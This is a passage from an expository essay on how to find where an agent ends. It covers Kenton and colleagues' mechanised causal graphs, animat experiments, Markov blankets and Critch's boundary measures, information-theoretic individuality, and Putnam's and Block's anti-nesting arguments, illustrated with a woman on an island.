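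$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

The chances change if somebody moves the cheese or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
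| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If the mouse is an agent, it will switch sides when p or q changes in this way, provided it can learn of the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine running the game many times so the mouse can adapt between rounds. Shoving the mouse left in a single round is a different kind of intervention, because it gives the mouse nothing to adapt to.

They represent this with two sets of variables. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice D, its position X and its reward U. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing. An ordinary causal graph has arrows from D to X and from X to U. The *mechanised causal graph* adds an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable, and an arrow from one mechanism to another wherever changing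 the first changes the second. In the mouse's graph, arrows run from p and q to the mouse's rule, against the direction of cause and effect in the game.

The procedure for finding agents works as follows:

1. Take a pair of variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary one of the pair. If the other responds for any setting of the rest, draw an arrow to it. Do this for every pair in both directions.
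2. Find the arrows between mechanisms that are *terminal*, meaning that they show what an agent cares about for its own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it can remain when W no longer affects anything else, but disappears when V no longer affects anything else.
3. If a terminal arrow points to the mechanism of a variable, label that variable a decision. If a terminal arrow leaves the mechanism of a variable, label that variable a utility, which is something an agent wants. Everything else is chance.
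4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice. The arrow from p to the mouse's rule therefore isn't terminal, and the mouse wants its position only as a means to something else. The arrow from q is terminal, because the reward has no further effects to cut. The mouse also ignores q once its choice no longer affects where it goes. So D is a decision, U is a utility, and there is one agent.

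### What the proof covers

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers every decision, every utility and the correct grouping into agents, if the real system meets five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a connected cluster, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents always choose a rule that is best for them, under every intervention.
- An agent that has several equally good rules always breaks the tie in the same way.
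- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way that leaves nothing to chance.

They also prove that, under further conditions, one can convert a mechanised graph into a diagram of the agents' choices and back without losing anything. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds a decision if the experimenter can change which policy is best for the agent and the agent can respond, but it may also label some things as decisions when they aren't.

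The assumption that agents always choose the best rule is strong, since the woman may keep fishing in the same spot out of habit. The experiments are also laborious, because with 20 variables of two values each, holding everything else fixed in every possible way takes about 100 million comparisons. Kenton and colleagues point out that faster methods exist, and they expect the procedure to be most practical in software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. Applied to people, it is mainly a guide to thought experiments.

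A subtler problem is that the clusters can merge separate agents. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to infer from what she does, and both want the same outcome. Terminal arrows run from that outcome to all of their decisions, so the procedure treats them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it.

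The procedure would also merge some of the agents in the flotilla. It would count ten captains bound for ten ports as ten agents, but an admiral and captains who all care only about the blockade as one. It handles the sisters on the island better than the regional test did, because it also tries the case in which one sister does nothing and the other then adapts. But if both sisters want only a sound roof, it merges them too. Merging is wrong for two sisters but perhaps right for the two hemispheres of a brain, so we can't fix the procedure simply by forbidding it to group decisions that share a utility.

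### Choosing the variables

In the case of the woman in the letter room, Kenton and colleagues' test does much better than a test of outcomes. Suppose the variables are what she writes, what comes out under the door and whether her correspondent is satisfied. If the postman starts swapping the envelopes for two addresses, she will learn to swap them first, while the door will still pass on whatever reaches it. The procedure therefore classifies what she writes as a decision and what comes out under the door as chance, even though every reply reaches the outside world through the door.

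If we leave her writing out of the model, though, what comes out under the door becomes the decision. Kenton and colleagues show this with a model of a thermometer, whose variables are the blueprint, the thermometer made from it and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people wanted a different temperature scale. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision. If we leave out whether the reading is correct, the blueprint is still a decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

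So an omitted decision reappears one step later in the chain of causes, and adding an earlier step can move it back. If we add a variable for the signals that leave the woman's brain, and her hand always responds to them in the same way, the decision moves from her writing to the signals. The procedure therefore doesn't stop the boundary from shrinking.

Kenton and colleagues do give advice on choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and set each variable, and no value of one should rule out a value of another. The last requirement matters for nested systems. "What the woman does" and "what the island does" can't both be variables, because she can't light a fire on the island while the island does nothing. We have to use the woman and the rest of the island instead. This avoids counting her twice, but to do it we must already have drawn a boundary around her.

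The number of agents in a model can depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's only goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately, so a detailed model of the program contains two agents. A model with fewer variables contains one agent, whose goal is to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

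Abel and colleagues take this dependence on the model as evidence that agency is relative. They argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causal variables we pick, and that this choice is separate from where we draw the boundary. The thermometer example partly supports them. But all three models are true, and they predict the same results for any experiment on the variables they share. They differ in which variable should be called the "decision", which matters a good deal if we want to know who the agent is.

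*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a harder objection. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. If we wrote the mouse's rule as an ordinary variable, the causal model would be essentially the same, but their procedure would no longer find an agent in it. They can reply that mechanisms stay fixed within a round and can change between rounds. This works for a game that somebody has already divided into rounds, but less well for a woman on an island, whose life has no predefined rounds.

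Time also affects where the boundary goes. If a heater started cooling the room, a thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program trained by reinforcement learning usually isn't an agent by itself once training has ended and it can no longer change, though the training process is. A program that can learn about a change while running can count as an agent by itself, such as a language model that a user tells that two commands have swapped meanings.

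The rudders of the crewless flotilla might start turning the wrong way. If the ships' computers could work this out, the agent would be the flotilla. If only the engineers could fix it, the agent would also include them, though they may live on another continent. Looking for the smallest boundary would not have led us to include the engineers.

### Later versions of the experiment

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on Kenton and colleagues' idea, and states that the term concerns what a system does rather than what it experiences. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses mechanised models to study groups. It represents mechanisms by their parameters, such as the numbers that define a neural network, and gives these parameters their own causal model. This approach suits AI systems because their rules for choosing actions are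 lists of numbers that someone can inspect and alter.

Other recent methods intervene across a boundary that someone has already drawn. For example, Liu's test of what an agent can influence requires a list of the agent's actions.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) measures influence in both directions. An experimenter randomly disturbs the system and measures how much this changes the probabilities of events in the environment, then disturbs the environment and measures the effect on the system. The paper treats "agent" and "environment" as two interacting parts specified by an observer, and the boundary between them as one of the experiment's settings. Measuring in both directions excludes a rock that the weather wears away, because the rock hardly affects the weather, but it can't exclude the island, because the island and the sea affect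 each other a lot.

### Actions caused from within

Another approach is to trace an action back to its causes and see how many of them were inside the agent. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti, Tononi and Albantakis did this with *animats*, simple simulated creatures. Each animat's brain had two sensor nodes, two motor nodes and up to four hidden nodes between them, and each node was either on or off.

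The animats lived at the bottom of a grid 35 squares wide and 16 high. Blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, and an animat had to move sideways to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The researchers used three versions of the task:

- In the baseline version, animats with two sensors had to catch blocks of width 1 and avoid blocks of width 3.
- In the one-sensor version, the task was the same but the animats had only one sensor.
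- In the hard version, animats with two sensors had to catch widths 1 and 4 and avoid widths 2 and 3.

For each version, the researchers evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 30,000 generations, with more successful animats more likely to reproduce. By the end, 49 of the baseline populations, 48 of the hard-version populations and only 11 of the one-sensor populations had reached a success rate of at least 80 per cent. The main one-sensor results come from those 11 populations.

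The researchers then looked for the cause of each movement among the states of the sensors and hidden nodes one step earlier. They measured the strength of a cause x of an effect y roughly as

$$\alpha = \min_{\Psi} \log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y)}{p_\Psi(x \mid y)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that x happened, given y. The denominator is the same probability after a cut Ψ that makes some parts of the cause and effect independent of the others. The minimum is over all possible cuts, so α is high only if every cut loses a lot of information. The cause is the set of nodes for which α is highest.

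In one step, an animat moved right because one motor was off and the other was on. The first motor was off because one sensor and one hidden node were both on, a cause with a strength of 1.415 bits. Since one of these two nodes was hidden, half of that strength counted as internal. The other sensor was connected to both motors but wasn't part of the cause of this movement. It was part of the cause when the animat made the same movement 17 steps later, a difference that a wiring diagram alone wouldn't have shown.

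Animats with one sensor relied more on their hidden nodes, which makes sense because they had to remember what they couldn't see at once. In the hard version, the internal share was about the same as in the baseline, but the immediate causes involved more nodes. The researchers also traced the causes of causes back up to 15 steps, stopping early if only sensors remained. These chains were longer and stronger in total than the baseline's in both more difficult versions, but only the one-sensor animats had a larger internal share.

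The measure rises when a task demands more memory, which is good evidence that it tracks something real about these brains. The study does not address whether the cause of a cause is always itself a cause, which philosophers still dispute. It also can't show us where to put the boundary, because the internal share of a given action's causes never falls when we enlarge the system. If we move the boundary from the woman's skin to the whole planet, a wave that prompts her to pull in her boat changes from an external cause to an internal one, and the planet would get the highest score.

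Juel and colleagues chose the animats' nodes in advance, so they suggest a stricter definition for future work. Under this definition, an agent has stable causal borders that it defines and maintains itself, and its actions originate inside them. They suggest finding these borders with measures of how tightly a system's parts are integrated, and mention statistical approaches as an alternative.

An agent's boundary might not be where the experimenters drew it. Albantakis reports in *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) that some animats don't meet the conditions for being causal entities separate from their environment. They catch and avoid blocks as if they meant to, but she attributes this apparent intention to the people watching them.

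## Finding a statistical separation between inside and outside

Juel and colleagues mention statistics as another way to find an agent's boundary. We could watch the woman on her island and her surroundings for a long time, without interfering with her, and look for a layer between them that explains all of their statistical dependence on each other. Once we knew the state of this layer, knowing the weather would not help us predict her thoughts, or vice versa. If exactly one layer had this property, we could call it her boundary without defining agency or setting a threshold.

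Such a layer is called a *Markov blanket*. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Judea Pearl's 1988 work on reasoning with probabilities and illustrates it with a version of his house alarm example. The alarm reacts to motion, whether from a burglar or a neighbour's cat, and sometimes to a power surge. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to phone if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

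To estimate the chance that John will phone, we need to know only whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. Also knowing about the burglar, the cat or the power supply would not change the estimate. The alarm and the tinnitus are therefore the Markov blanket of John's call.

In a causal graph without loops, the blanket of a variable contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of the motion therefore includes the power surge, which can also set off the alarm, because if the alarm rang without a surge, something probably moved. It also includes the burglar, who causes the motion but isn't a physical boundary around it. At this stage, a blanket is only a list of the variables we need to estimate another variable.

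### Four variables on an island

To apply this to an agent, we divide the world into four variables: the inside *i*, the sensing part *s*, the acting part *a* and the outside *o*. The sensing and acting parts form a blanket if

$$P(i, o \mid s, a) = P(i \mid s, a)\,P(o \mid s, a).$$

In other words, once we know *s* and *a*, the inside and the outside are independent.

Let *o* be whether a ship is near the reef, *s* whether the woman sees a light, *i* whether she believes there is a ship, and *a* whether she raises a lantern. Suppose there is a ship on half of all nights, *s* matches *o* nine times out of ten, *i* matches *s* nine times out of ten, and *a* matches *i* eight times out of ten.

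Her belief depends a lot on the ship. She believes in it 82 per cent of the time when it is there and 18 per cent of the time when it isn't. But if we already know that she sees a light and has raised her lantern, the chance that she believes in the ship is about 97 per cent whether or not it is there. The ship can affect her belief only through what she sees, so her sight and her lantern separate her belief from the ship.

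### Friston's soup

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use blankets to say what makes something a separate thing. Their *free energy principle* holds, roughly, that to keep itself going, a system must prevent its sensations from becoming too surprising, given its model of the world. It can do this by improving the model or by acting on the world. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) adds that the blanket both separates a thing from its environment and connects the two, and that anything that keeps its blanket for some time must be tracking its environment. On this view, a cell that loses its blanket dissolves into its surroundings, so maintaining the blanket is part of staying alive.

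Friston supported this in 2013 with a simulation of a "primordial soup", which Bruineberg and colleagues describe in detail. Particles moved through a thick fluid and affected one another over short distances, both mechanically and electrochemically. A third of them could not affect the others electrochemically. The particles settled into a blob, and Friston then looked for a blanket in it:

1. He recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically.
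2. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside.
3. He found their blanket from their direct causes, their direct effects and the other causes of those effects.
4. He called a blanket particle sensory if something outside affected it, and active otherwise.

The sensory and active particles formed a shell around the inside, like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the forces acted only over short distances. They also ask why the analysis ignored the mechanical forces, and point out that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a very different graph.

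The second step matters most here. The blanket surrounds those eight particles because Friston chose eight. If he had chosen one or twenty, the same method would have found a blanket around that. The method finds the boundary of something we have already picked out, which is also the problem with the smallest-container rule.

### When the woman remembers

Memory also makes the formula hard to satisfy. Suppose the woman saw the ship's light an hour ago, and the ship has since gone behind a headland. She now sees only darkness, and her lantern is down, but she still correctly believes the ship is there. Her belief and the ship are no longer independent given what she sees and does now. An agent that remembers anything about its surroundings therefore tends to violate the independence condition that defines its blanket.

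The free energy principle assumes that, under some conditions, Markov blankets arise when the inside and the outside have no direct connection. The woman's mind and the ship are not directly connected, but they share a past. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) disputes the assumption for systems out of equilibrium, which include all living things.

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* avoids the problem by asking what crosses the boundary from one moment to the next. To measure this, he uses *mutual information*, which is how much we learn about one thing by observing another. Let H(X) be the *entropy* of X, our uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is

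$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where H(X,Y) is our uncertainty about the pair. It is zero if X and Y are independent. I(X;Y | Z) is what X and Y still tell us about each other when we already know Z.

Critch then defines two kinds of leak. If a prime marks the next moment, they are

$$\text{infiltration} = I(i', a';\, o \mid i, a, s)$$
$$\text{exfiltration} = I(s', o';\, i \mid a, s, o).$$

Infiltration is how much the outside helps us predict the system's next inner state and action, beyond what the system's own present state tells us. Exfiltration is how much the inside helps us predict what happens next outside and at the senses, beyond what their present state and the system's actions tell us. Critch combines the values of each measure over time, for example by averaging them. The boundary is perfect if both results are zero, though he expects real boundaries only to come close.

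Memory is no longer a problem, because the woman's belief about the ship is already part of *i*. Once we know *i*, information about the ship behind the headland doesn't improve our prediction of what she will think next.

### What counts as a crossing

Light that enters the woman's eyes doesn't infiltrate her, since it goes through her senses. But suppose a gas she can't smell leaks into her hut on half of all nights, and she faints whenever it does. If we measure once an hour, the infiltration is one bit, because by knowing whether the gas leaked that night we learn one bit about her next state that we couldn't have learned from anything in her or her senses. It would be exfiltration if someone could read her brain waves from a boat, but not if they read her diary aloud, since writing the diary was something she did.

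*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a simplified account of Critch's idea, defines a violation of a person's boundary as infiltration. Critch is more lenient. He imagines two single-celled creatures, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Something crosses Bailey's boundary, but Critch doesn't consider it a violation if Bailey opened up according to its own way of making decisions. A commenter on the simplified account has the opposite worry, that an attacker may be able to do harm using only the proper channels. A forged letter enters through the woman's eyes without crossing her boundary, though it could harm her more than the gas.

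Whether something crosses the boundary also depends on how often we measure. If we measure every millisecond, the gas reaches the lining of her lungs before it affects the rest of her. If we count the lining as part of the boundary, the infiltration disappears. Nothing gets through a layer of matter without being inside it for a moment. So if we measure often enough, we can draw a nearly perfect boundary around any region, including a cube of seawater, by using its outer layer for sensing and the layer beneath for acting.

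The length of the time steps matters a great deal for finding agents, though Critch doesn't think it is crucial. Over a day, currents replace the water in the cube, so the cube's future depends mostly on what was outside it, while the woman's future still depends largely on her own memories and habits. Longer steps therefore distinguish her from the cube of seawater, but not from a boulder, which leaks even less than she does.

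Critch's full definition of a living system also requires the inside and the boundary together to carry out a decision-making process that keeps the boundary and its parts in existence. He represents this process by a rule that gives probabilities for *i*′ and *a*′ from *i*, *a* and *s* alone. No such rule can be perfectly accurate if there is any infiltration. But he counts any function of this form as a decision rule, including "stay as you are", which fits a boulder very well. To exclude the boulder, we would need a stricter account of decisions, such as Kenton and colleagues' requirement that an agent would adapt if its actions had different effects.

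### How well a group holds together

A blanket tells us how separate something is, but not whether its parts have anything to do with each other. Two boulders on opposite sides of the island have a very good boundary between them and the rest of the world. Weinbaum and Veitas (2014), in *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, use a ratio that measures both, building on work by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman. The *integration* of a set of parts is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero if the parts are independent and grows as they constrain one another. The *cluster ratio* is

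$$\frac{\sum_k H(x_k) - H(S)}{I(S;\, \text{rest})},$$

where the x's are the parts of S. A set with a ratio of 1 or less doesn't stand out from its surroundings, while a ratio far above 1 indicates a distinct cluster.

Suppose Marta has two lamps that are both lit on half of all nights and both dark on the rest. Joss also has two lamps that go on and off together, and they match Marta's on three nights out of four. Marta's pair has an integration of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit and shares about 0.19 bits with Joss's pair, so the ratio of integration to shared information is about 5.3 for each pair. If we instead pair one of Marta's lamps with one of Joss's, the integration is only 0.19 bits, and the new pair shares 1.81 bits with the other two lamps, which gives a ratio of about 0.1. The measure therefore groups the lamps by owner without using any information about who owns them.

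Now suppose a ship anchors offshore. Its lamp matches Marta's on three nights out of five and has no other connection with Joss's.

| Set of lamps | Integration (bits) | Information shared with the rest (bits) | Cluster ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's two | 1.00 | 0.21 | 4.7 |
| Joss's two | 1.00 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Marta's two and one of Joss's | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| All four on the island | 2.19 | 0.03 | 75 |

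Weinbaum and Veitas exclude the whole population and look for the set with the highest ratio among those that contain no set with a higher one. This rule gave us Marta's pair or Joss's before the ship arrived, but it gives us all four lamps with the ship there, even though nothing has changed on the island. A faint connection to something further away has merged the two clusters into one.

Weinbaum and Veitas warn that their simplified formula ignores differences in size. Dividing the integration by the number of lamps wouldn't help here, because the island would still score about seven times as high as either pair. The ratio is higher for more isolated groups, and the island is more isolated from a passing ship than its inhabitants are from each other. The ratio also doesn't distinguish quarrels from cooperation. If Joss's lamps were lit on three quarters of the nights when Marta's were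 dark, and dark on three quarters of the nights when hers were lit, every number in the table would stay the same.

The same calculation can identify more clusters, and Weinbaum and Veitas stress that a cluster's members may change from moment to moment. Tononi later built a theory of consciousness on the idea of integration, and that theory has its own rule for overlapping systems.

### Predicting one's own future

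Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, ask how visitors to another planet could find the living individuals there without knowing what to expect. They suggest looking for things that carry information from their own past into their future. Let S be the present state of a candidate system, E the state of its environment and S′ the next state of the system. We can split what the present tells us about the system's future into two parts:

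$$I(S';\, S, E) = I(S';\, S) + I(S';\, E \mid S).$$

The first part is the system's *autonomy*, how well it predicts itself. The second is the new information it gets from the environment. When this is zero, the system is *informationally closed*. A closed system can still depend on its environment, as long as it already contains everything needed to predict the environment's effects. For example, the woman could be closed with respect to the tides if she knew the tide table by heart.

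When the system and its environment contain the same information, it is unclear which should get the credit. Krakauer and colleagues therefore define a second kind of autonomy, I(S′; S | E), which counts only the information the system adds to what the environment provides. The first kind minus the second is large when the system holds information about its environment and uses it. The difference can also be negative. Suppose a flag will be red tomorrow if exactly one of two conditions holds today, and not otherwise. One condition is inside the system and the other is outside, and each has an even chance of holding. Neither alone helps predict the flag's colour, but together they determine it, so the difference is −1. This example is hard to reconcile with Krakauer and colleagues' later statement that they expect high values where a system and its environment combine in complex ways, as in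 a colony.

One way to find a boundary is to start with a small system and add variables until adding more no longer improves predictions of what the system will do. If autonomy rises and the new information from outside falls, the added variable probably belongs to the individual. An animal's metabolism helps predict what its muscles will do, so it belongs inside, but a second animal's limbs probably don't help.

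Both conditions are necessary, because autonomy never falls as a system grows. Suppose a hermit on another planet is as predictable as the woman. Adding him to her system would double its autonomy, because the pair would predict both his future and hers. But adding him wouldn't reduce the new information she gets from her environment, so the second condition excludes him.

The procedure can put a neighbour inside an agent's boundary. Suppose Marta and Joss each fly a red or a blue flag, and each always picks the colour the other didn't fly the day before. If all four combinations are equally likely, we can't use Marta's flag today to predict her flag tomorrow, so her autonomy is zero, and one bit comes from Joss. Together, they have an autonomy of two bits, and nothing comes from outside. The procedure therefore draws one boundary around both of them, even though each aims only to disagree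 with the other.

Krakauer and colleagues might accept this result. They allow individuality to come in degrees and individuals to contain other individuals, as cells contain organelles, and they expect to find new individuals at the level of societies. They don't know the right variables or time scale in advance either, and hope to find them through the search. Real people also have much more going on inside them than flags, so Marta would probably have plenty of autonomy herself. But the method would then identify Marta, Joss and perhaps the pair as individuals, and we would still have to decide which of them are agents.

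### Following a grasshopper

All of these measures are harder to use when the agent moves. If our variables describe fixed places, a grasshopper occupies one set of them before it jumps and another afterwards. A fixed set will always enclose the grasshopper only if it covers everywhere the grasshopper might go, and then most of its variables will describe the surrounding grass.

Demski raised this kind of objection to blankets in a post he no longer endorses. In the discussion of the simplified account of Critch's idea, one commenter replies that independence doesn't have to follow a fixed graph, so a blanket could in principle move, though the commenter admits to having no full answer yet. Another suggests using variables that belong to the grasshopper, such as its hunger, its temperature and its distance from the shade. Jumping then changes the value of one variable without moving the boundary.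 A biologist would surely describe a grasshopper this way, but the description works because the biologist has already found the grasshopper. A third commenter asks how an AI system would find these properties.

Biehl instead looks for patterns that extend through time as well as space. He notes that some methods, including Friston's blankets (at least as formulated in 2013), work one moment at a time and have trouble matching what they find from one moment to the next. Biehl treats the grasshopper's whole path, including the jump, as a single pattern, so he doesn't need to match patterns between moments.

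He counts such a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. To test this, he divides the pattern into parts in every possible way, measures how much the parts raise one another's probability under each division, and takes the lowest value as the pattern's score. A grasshopper should score high, because if we find the front half of one, the back half is very probably attached. Adding a pebble to the pattern should lower the score, because the grasshopper and the pebble hardly make each other more probable.

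Soap bubbles also pass this test, as Biehl points out. He treats being an entity as only the first requirement for being an agent. The others are perceiving, acting and pursuing goals, and his thesis doesn't define the pursuit of goals. The calculation takes far too long for large systems without considerable approximation, and his worked examples have only two variables that change over time.

### Searching unlabelled data

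A practical test would be to give a computer a recording of a world in which nobody has labelled the agents, and see whether it could find them. The search might go as follows:

1. Discard the variables that never change.
2. Sort the rest into groups that share a lot of information.
3. Check whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak.
4. If any group fails, sort the variables into fewer groups and check again.

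The fourth step causes trouble for agents that interact. If Marta and Joss draw water from the same well, observing one gives information about the other, and their groups may fail the check. The computer then tries fewer, larger groups until it finds one that contains them both. Allowing a larger leak would help, but somebody would have to choose its size, which brings back the threshold problem. The result also depends on the length of the recording. A shutter that the woman closes once a year will look like part of the scenery if the recording covers only one summer.

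Sorting by shared information would also group agents that behave identically, just as it would group two weather vanes on distant roofs that always point the same way. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) makes the more general point that exact copies can't be told apart by the information they contain. The paper proposes intervening instead. If we turn one vane by hand and the other doesn't move, there are two of them. This means giving up on finding agents just by watching. The paper also counts individuals at many settings of a threshold, and treats a division as more marked if it lasts over a wider range of settings, which avoids having to defend a single threshold.

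### Cells, planets and ordinary rocks

Even a perfect method for finding blankets would find too many. Each of the woman's cells has a membrane, the woman has skin, and the island has a shoreline. Bruineberg and colleagues list work that applies blankets to living systems, societies and the climate. They also quote a paper that compares a blanket to the surface of a cell, our sense organs, and web pages surrounding a particular province of the internet.

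People who favour blankets usually see this as an advantage, because life is organised at many levels. The philosopher Andy Clark, for instance, writes that the boundaries that blankets indicate are often "malleable (over time) and multiple (at a given time)". That is a good reply if the aim is to describe living things, but it doesn't help us choose between the cell, the woman and the planet. We can't just choose the smallest blanket either, because it would enclose something much smaller than the woman.

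Things that aren't alive have blankets too. In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Ramstead discusses the argument that the free energy principle can't apply to everything because it requires blankets, which some interesting systems lack. He replies that as systems gain variables, the chance of finding a blanket between their parts approaches 1. These blankets are soft, meaning they let some influence through, and a number called the blanket index measures how far each is from a perfect blanket.

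This answers the objection about systems without blankets, but it makes blankets less useful for finding agents. If nearly every large system has one, having one is very weak evidence of agency. Requiring a low index wouldn't solve this, because a boulder would probably have a lower index than the woman, who spends her day looking at things, eating and talking to visitors. Defenders could answer that she actively maintains her boundary and the boulder doesn't. That difference is important, but we would then be identifying agents by what they do to maintain their blankets, and we would still need a test for that.

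### The map and the island

Bruineberg and colleagues make a more basic criticism. They use *Pearl blanket* for Pearl's original concept, a set of variables in someone's model, and *Friston blanket* for the supposed physical boundary. They compare the first to the contour lines on a map and the second to the mountains and rivers. They argue that much of the literature conflates the two. For example, they cite a paper that first says we can describe a system's boundary as a blanket, and a page later says that the system's existence depends on conserving it. The mathematics supports the first claim but not the second, which needs a separate philosophical argument.

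The model can change while the thing it describes stays the same. If we added the neighbours' phone batteries to the model of the alarm, the blanket of John's call would grow. Scientists choose their variables partly to keep a model simple enough for the question they are asking. If a blanket depends on that choice, we can't use it alone to determine where the woman ends.

Several replies accept part of this. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to treat a useful description as a discovery about what exists, but they see a continuum of interpretations where Bruineberg and colleagues see two kinds. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, also criticises the division into two kinds. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder"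 because a thinking creature needs some idea of where it stops and the world begins, so the beholder may be the agent itself. Without that idea, the creature could not tell changes it made from changes it merely observed, and so could not learn what its actions do.

The comparison with maps suggests a more moderate conclusion than the charge might seem to require. A cartographer decides how far apart to draw the contour lines, but the ground really is steep where the lines are close together. Similarly, once we have chosen the variables and the length of a step, the amount that passes through the woman's skin without going through her senses is a fact about the island. If this leakage dropped sharply at her skin under many reasonable choices of variables, that would be good evidence of a boundary there. There would be similar evidence at the membranes of her cells and perhaps at the shoreline,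 so we would still have to say which of these boundaries belongs to an agent.

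## Taking the most integrated system instead of the smallest

Philosophers of mind face a similar choice between nested systems such as the cell, the woman and the planet when they ask which one is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. A system may be conscious without being much of an agent, or the reverse. A woman who lies awake but paralysed has experiences and can do almost nothing, while a company can pursue a goal for decades even though most people think it feels nothing. So a rule for finding the conscious system needs a separate argument before we can use it to find the agent. These rules are still worth examining because one of them can select a larger system over the smaller ones inside it.

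The rules are *anti-nesting principles*, under which nothing with a mind can be a proper part of something else with a mind.

### Putnam's bees

*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) proposes that pain is a functional state. Whether a creature is in pain then depends on how its internal states relate to one another, to its senses and to its movements, whatever it is made of. One reason Putnam gives is that octopuses, he is certain, feel pain, and he thinks it would be an ambitious guess that the same physical state underlies pain in an octopus and a mammal.

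Putnam describes a creature with a machine table. The table gives the probabilities of the next state and of each movement for every combination of internal state and sensory inputs. He holds that a creature can feel pain only if a table of the right kind describes it. He doesn't fully specify the right kind, but it would include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

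He then adds the proviso that anything that can feel pain can't be divided into parts that each have a table of this kind. The only reason he gives is to rule out "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers". A swarm might well have preferences, learn and react to damage, so without the proviso his theory could imply that the swarm feels pain, and he doesn't explain why that would be wrong.

Putnam's proviso, like the minimal-agent rule, excludes a whole when a part of it already qualifies. If each bee can feel pain, the swarm can't, even if it meets the other conditions.

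### A person made of ships

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, tests the proviso on a robot that looks human from outside. Its head contains a crowd of little men, each of whom follows one line of a machine table that describes you. In a larger version, the billion people of China do the same job for an hour, using two-way radios that connect them to an artificial body. Block doubts that either system feels anything, though both have your functional organisation. Putnam's proviso looks like a way to exclude them, but Block finds that it depends on how we read it:

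1. If a creature fails only when all of its parts could feel pain, the robot passes, because its mechanical body feels nothing.
2. If a creature fails when any part could feel pain, pregnant women and people with sentient parasites fail.
3. If a creature fails only when such a part plays a crucial role in giving the whole its functional organisation, the robot fails and pregnant women pass.

The third reading gives the intended answers, so Block looks for a counterexample to it. He imagines a distant region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are much smaller than our elementary particles. They discover our kind of matter and imitate it by building ships the size of electrons and protons, which they fly exactly as those particles would move. Generators aboard the ships give off the right radiation. Together, the ships have all the chemical properties of oxygen,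 carbon and other elements.

You then settle in that region without knowing any of this. You breathe the air and eat plants that grow there. A body constantly exchanges its molecules with its surroundings, so after a few years you consist mainly of inhabited ships. Your matter would lose its properties if the crews stopped flying them. Block thinks you would feel pain and think just as before, because the electrochemistry of your brain hasn't changed.

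One possible defense of the proviso is that the crews' role isn't crucial in the relevant sense, because they supply ordinary chemistry and any other matter with the same chemistry would do. But the same reasoning applies to the China system, which would work just as well with other people who followed the table. Block concludes that what matters is how the mental life of the parts contributes to the working of the whole. The ships change your microphysics without changing your psychology, whereas the little men replace the processes that psychologists and brain scientists study.

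The China system also shows why a functionalist might want some rule about nesting. A flood on the Yangtze could disrupt the system in a way it couldn't disrupt you, which seems to show that the two have different tables. Block replies that whoever names a system gets to decide which signals count as its inputs, and he counts only nerve signals in the artificial body. He adds that functionalism requires only that a system have the right table under some way of drawing the line between inside and outside. Without a further rule, there is a mind for every boundary that yields a suitable table.

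### What integrated information measures

*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, also forbids nested minds, but it allows the whole to be the mind instead of the part. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out its current form in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from experience instead of behaviour and list five properties that they think every experience must have. An experience exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured. They then work out what a physical system would need in order to have each property.

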